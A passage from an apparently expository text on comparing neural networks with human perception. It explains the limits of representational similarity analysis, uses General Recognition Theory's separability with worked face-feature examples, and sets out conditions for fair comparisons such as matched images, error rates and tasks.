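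Another approach is to infer the dimensions from behaviour. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* fitted dimensions to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects and to choices computed from VGG-16's activations. Visual properties dominated the network's dimensions much more than people's, which depended more on what the objects were. If this is generally true, a design that crosses two visual properties may suit the network better than people, and one that crosses two semantic properties may suit people better.

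### Similar distances, different features

Researchers often use representational similarity analysis to compare networks with people without specifying dimensions. They measure the distance between every pair of images in a network's layer, obtain the corresponding distances for people from similarity judgements or brain recordings, and correlate the two sets. A high correlation means that the same pairs of images tend to be similar for the network and for people, but the two may still use different features or differ in how independently they process them.

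Two mouths and two pairs of eyes can be combined into four faces. If changing the mouth moves a person's representation of a face by 1, and changing the eyes moves it by 5 along a perpendicular axis, then the six distances between the representations are 1 and 1 when only the mouth changes, 5 and 5 when only the eyes change, and about 5.1 and 5.1 when both change. The table compares these distances with those of three hypothetical networks.

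| Network | Correlation with people's distances |
|---|---:|
| Same effects, but each unit mixes the mouth and the eyes | 1.00 |
| Wide eyes double the effect of the mouth | 0.98 |
| Same axes as people, but the mouth has an effect of 5 and the eyes of 1 | −0.46 |

The first network's layer is the people's space rotated by 45°. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the method can't detect it, although neither unit is still separable. In the second network, the features interact strongly, but most of the distances depend on the eyes, which obscures the change in the mouth's effect. Only the third network shares the people's perfect separability, but it scores by far the lowest because it gives the features different weights.

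The method can also fail to distinguish features that occur together in the images. Suppose people compare objects only by shape and a network only by surface. Given two furry animals and two metal vehicles, both would group the animals together and the vehicles together, so the correlation would be 1. In a factorial design, with a furry animal, a metal animal, a furry vehicle and a metal vehicle, the correlation would be −0.5.

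Choosing the images factorially therefore removes the second problem but not the first, because the analysis still uses only distances, and the properties that GRT defines depend on directions and on the shape of the noise. The interaction contrast would identify the second network, because the effect of the mouth is 1 with narrow eyes and 2 with wide ones.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The human experiments suggest that a fair comparison between people and a network should use the same individual images for both, with enough versions that one unclear picture can't determine the result. They also suggest analyzing each picture separately where there are enough trials, so that differences between pictures aren't mistaken for correlations within the observer.

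The error rates also have to match, because an effect of fixed size can vanish when errors are rare. Suppose the evidence for a smile has a mean of 2 and a cut-off of 1, and wide eyes raise the mean by 0.4. With a noise standard deviation of 1, people recognise the smile on 84.1% of trials with narrow eyes and 91.9% with wide ones. A network with the same means and cut-off but a noise standard deviation of 0.25 recognises it on more than 99.99% of trials either way. An experimenter who compared only the errors would conclude that people violate separability and the network doesn't.

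Adding pixel noise until the network's error rate matches people's would remove this difference. The error rates should match for each feature, not just overall. If the network judged the mouth as poorly as people do in inverted faces, it could pass the test only because those judgments were already too poor for the other feature to disturb. Matching error rates on both features still doesn't make the noise equal. Showing people and the network the same noisy images equates the noise in the images, but people also have internal noise and lapses of attention.

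An experimenter can imitate those lapses by varying the contrast of the images from trial to trial. At low contrast, the evidence for both features should move towards the middle together. If a network with additive features then shows the same alternating correlations as in the table above, that would strengthen the case that lapses cause these correlations in people.

The network's task also has to match the one people did. In the identification experiments people reported both features, so the network should either decide on each feature or choose among all four combinations. Giving it a separate readout with a fixed cut-off for each feature rules out the decisional effects that people show in the identity task. Only the perceptual results are then comparable, and for people those still depend on assuming either decisional separability or universal perception.

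Experimenters can use a network to check such assumptions. They could treat several readouts of one noisy layer as observers who share the same perception but decide differently, and separately trained networks as observers who may perceive the faces differently. They would fit GRT-wIND only to the confusion matrices, as they do with people. They could then measure every distribution directly to see when the method recovers the true source of an interaction.
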